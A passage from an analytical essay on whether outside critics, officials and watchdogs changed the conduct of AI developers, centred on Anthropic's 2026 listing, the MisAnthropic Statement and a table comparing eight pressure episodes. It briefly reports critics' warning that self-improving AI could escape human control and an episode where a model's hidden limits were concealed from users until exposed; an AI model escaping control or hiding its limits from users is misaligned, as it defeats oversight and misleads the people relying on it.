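METR's staff started working at Anthropic on 12 August, four weeks before Coxon spoke out, so his warning did not start the project. The public alarm may have turned temporary work into a lasting commitment, but Anthropic has made no statement linking the two. Coxon's warning was also about stopping the race rather than auditing the developers in it.

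Another critic, New York City comptroller Mark Levine, asked Anthropic in October to pause a listing that could value it at $2 trillion until it had dealt with its safety and governance problems, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine oversees pension funds that held $330 billion in August. In November, officials from five Democratic-led states pressed the company to explain how it could warn of catastrophe and still go public, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026). The listing went ahead on 19 November.

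The day before, the Center for AI Safety had published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment.

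The coalition was unusually broad. It included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Max Tegmark, who wants to slow AI down, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. A few signatories have other reasons to oppose Anthropic, though that does not explain why the mathematicians signed. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, which is suing Anthropic.

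Anthropic responded publicly in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

The statement had no obvious effect on investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest share sale ever. By the end of the first day, its market value had risen 17% to about $1.76 trillion. It had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November, but a sell-off in AI shares had started before the listing, and nobody has tied the fall to the statement.

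A more basic problem under the test of influence is that the statement does not ask Anthropic to do anything in particular. It asks people to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power. If Anthropic restored its pause commitment next year, the signatories could claim some credit, but their claim would be stronger if they had asked for it. The statement may still influence researchers who are deciding where to work, but it is too early to tell after only a few weeks.

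### Comparing the episodes

| Outsiders and developer | Lever | What changed | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general and nonprofits; OpenAI, 2025 | Power to go to court | Decision: nonprofit kept control | Strong for the officials, moderate for the nonprofits |
| Journalists and researchers; Google, 2025 | Publicity | Document: came out sooner | Moderate |
| Midas Project; xAI, 2025 | Publicity | Document: came out three months late | Weak |
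| Safety critics; Anthropic, February 2026 | Reputation | Nothing: Anthropic dropped its commitment | None |
| Researchers and users; Anthropic, June 2026 | Users' trust | Practice: hidden limits became visible | Strong |
| Coxon; Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Publicity | Practice: more access for METR | Weak |
| New York City's comptroller; Anthropic, October 2026 | Pension money | Nothing: the listing went ahead | None |
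| MisAnthropic signatories; Anthropic, November 2026 | Reputation | Nothing so far | None so far |

The only big decision that outsiders helped to reverse was OpenAI's on its restructuring, which was also the only case in which they could appeal to someone with the legal power to stop the company. Legal power alone does not explain the reversal, because California's attorney general can also enforce SB 53, and the Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers has produced no visible result. The difference may be that inaction by officials hurt OpenAI during the restructuring. The company needed to know that the attorneys general would not oppose its plan, and every month without an answer put investment at risk, whereas it benefits if officials do not act on the SB 53 complaint. If this is right, outsiders have the most influence when a developer is waiting for official approval.

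Where nobody had legal power, the demands that succeeded required little of developers. Google had to finish a document early, and Anthropic had to tell users about limits that it kept in place. Anthropic neither kept its commitment to pause nor postponed an $81 billion share sale, both of which would have been far larger concessions.

Outside scrutiny also seems to work better when it comes from people the company needs. Fable 5's critics included researchers and programmers who use such models in their work. In 2024 OpenAI gave up its restrictive exit agreements within a week of press reports that its own staff could read. Levine's failure is a warning against expecting too much from investors, who Cibralic and colleagues hope will consider safety in their checks before investing. One pension official has little power over a company when many other people want its shares.

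The eight episodes are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because none involved an easily met demand backed by legal power or a burdensome one backed by a customer revolt.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because campaigners publicise their victories and journalists like to report a company backing down. Suppose outsiders make 100 demands and developers were already going to meet ten of them. Even if the pressure has no effect, there will be ten apparent successes to write about, and few people will remember the other 90 demands. The bias can also run the other way, because a developer may drop a plan when it expects an outcry, and a private warning from an evaluator may never become public.

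Watchdog groups could make it easier to tell whether pressure changed what developers did by publishing every demand they make, with the date and an estimate of how likely the developer was to meet it anyway. If they expected developers to meet 10 of 100 demands without pressure and developers met 25, pressure would plausibly explain the other 15, provided the estimates were honest.
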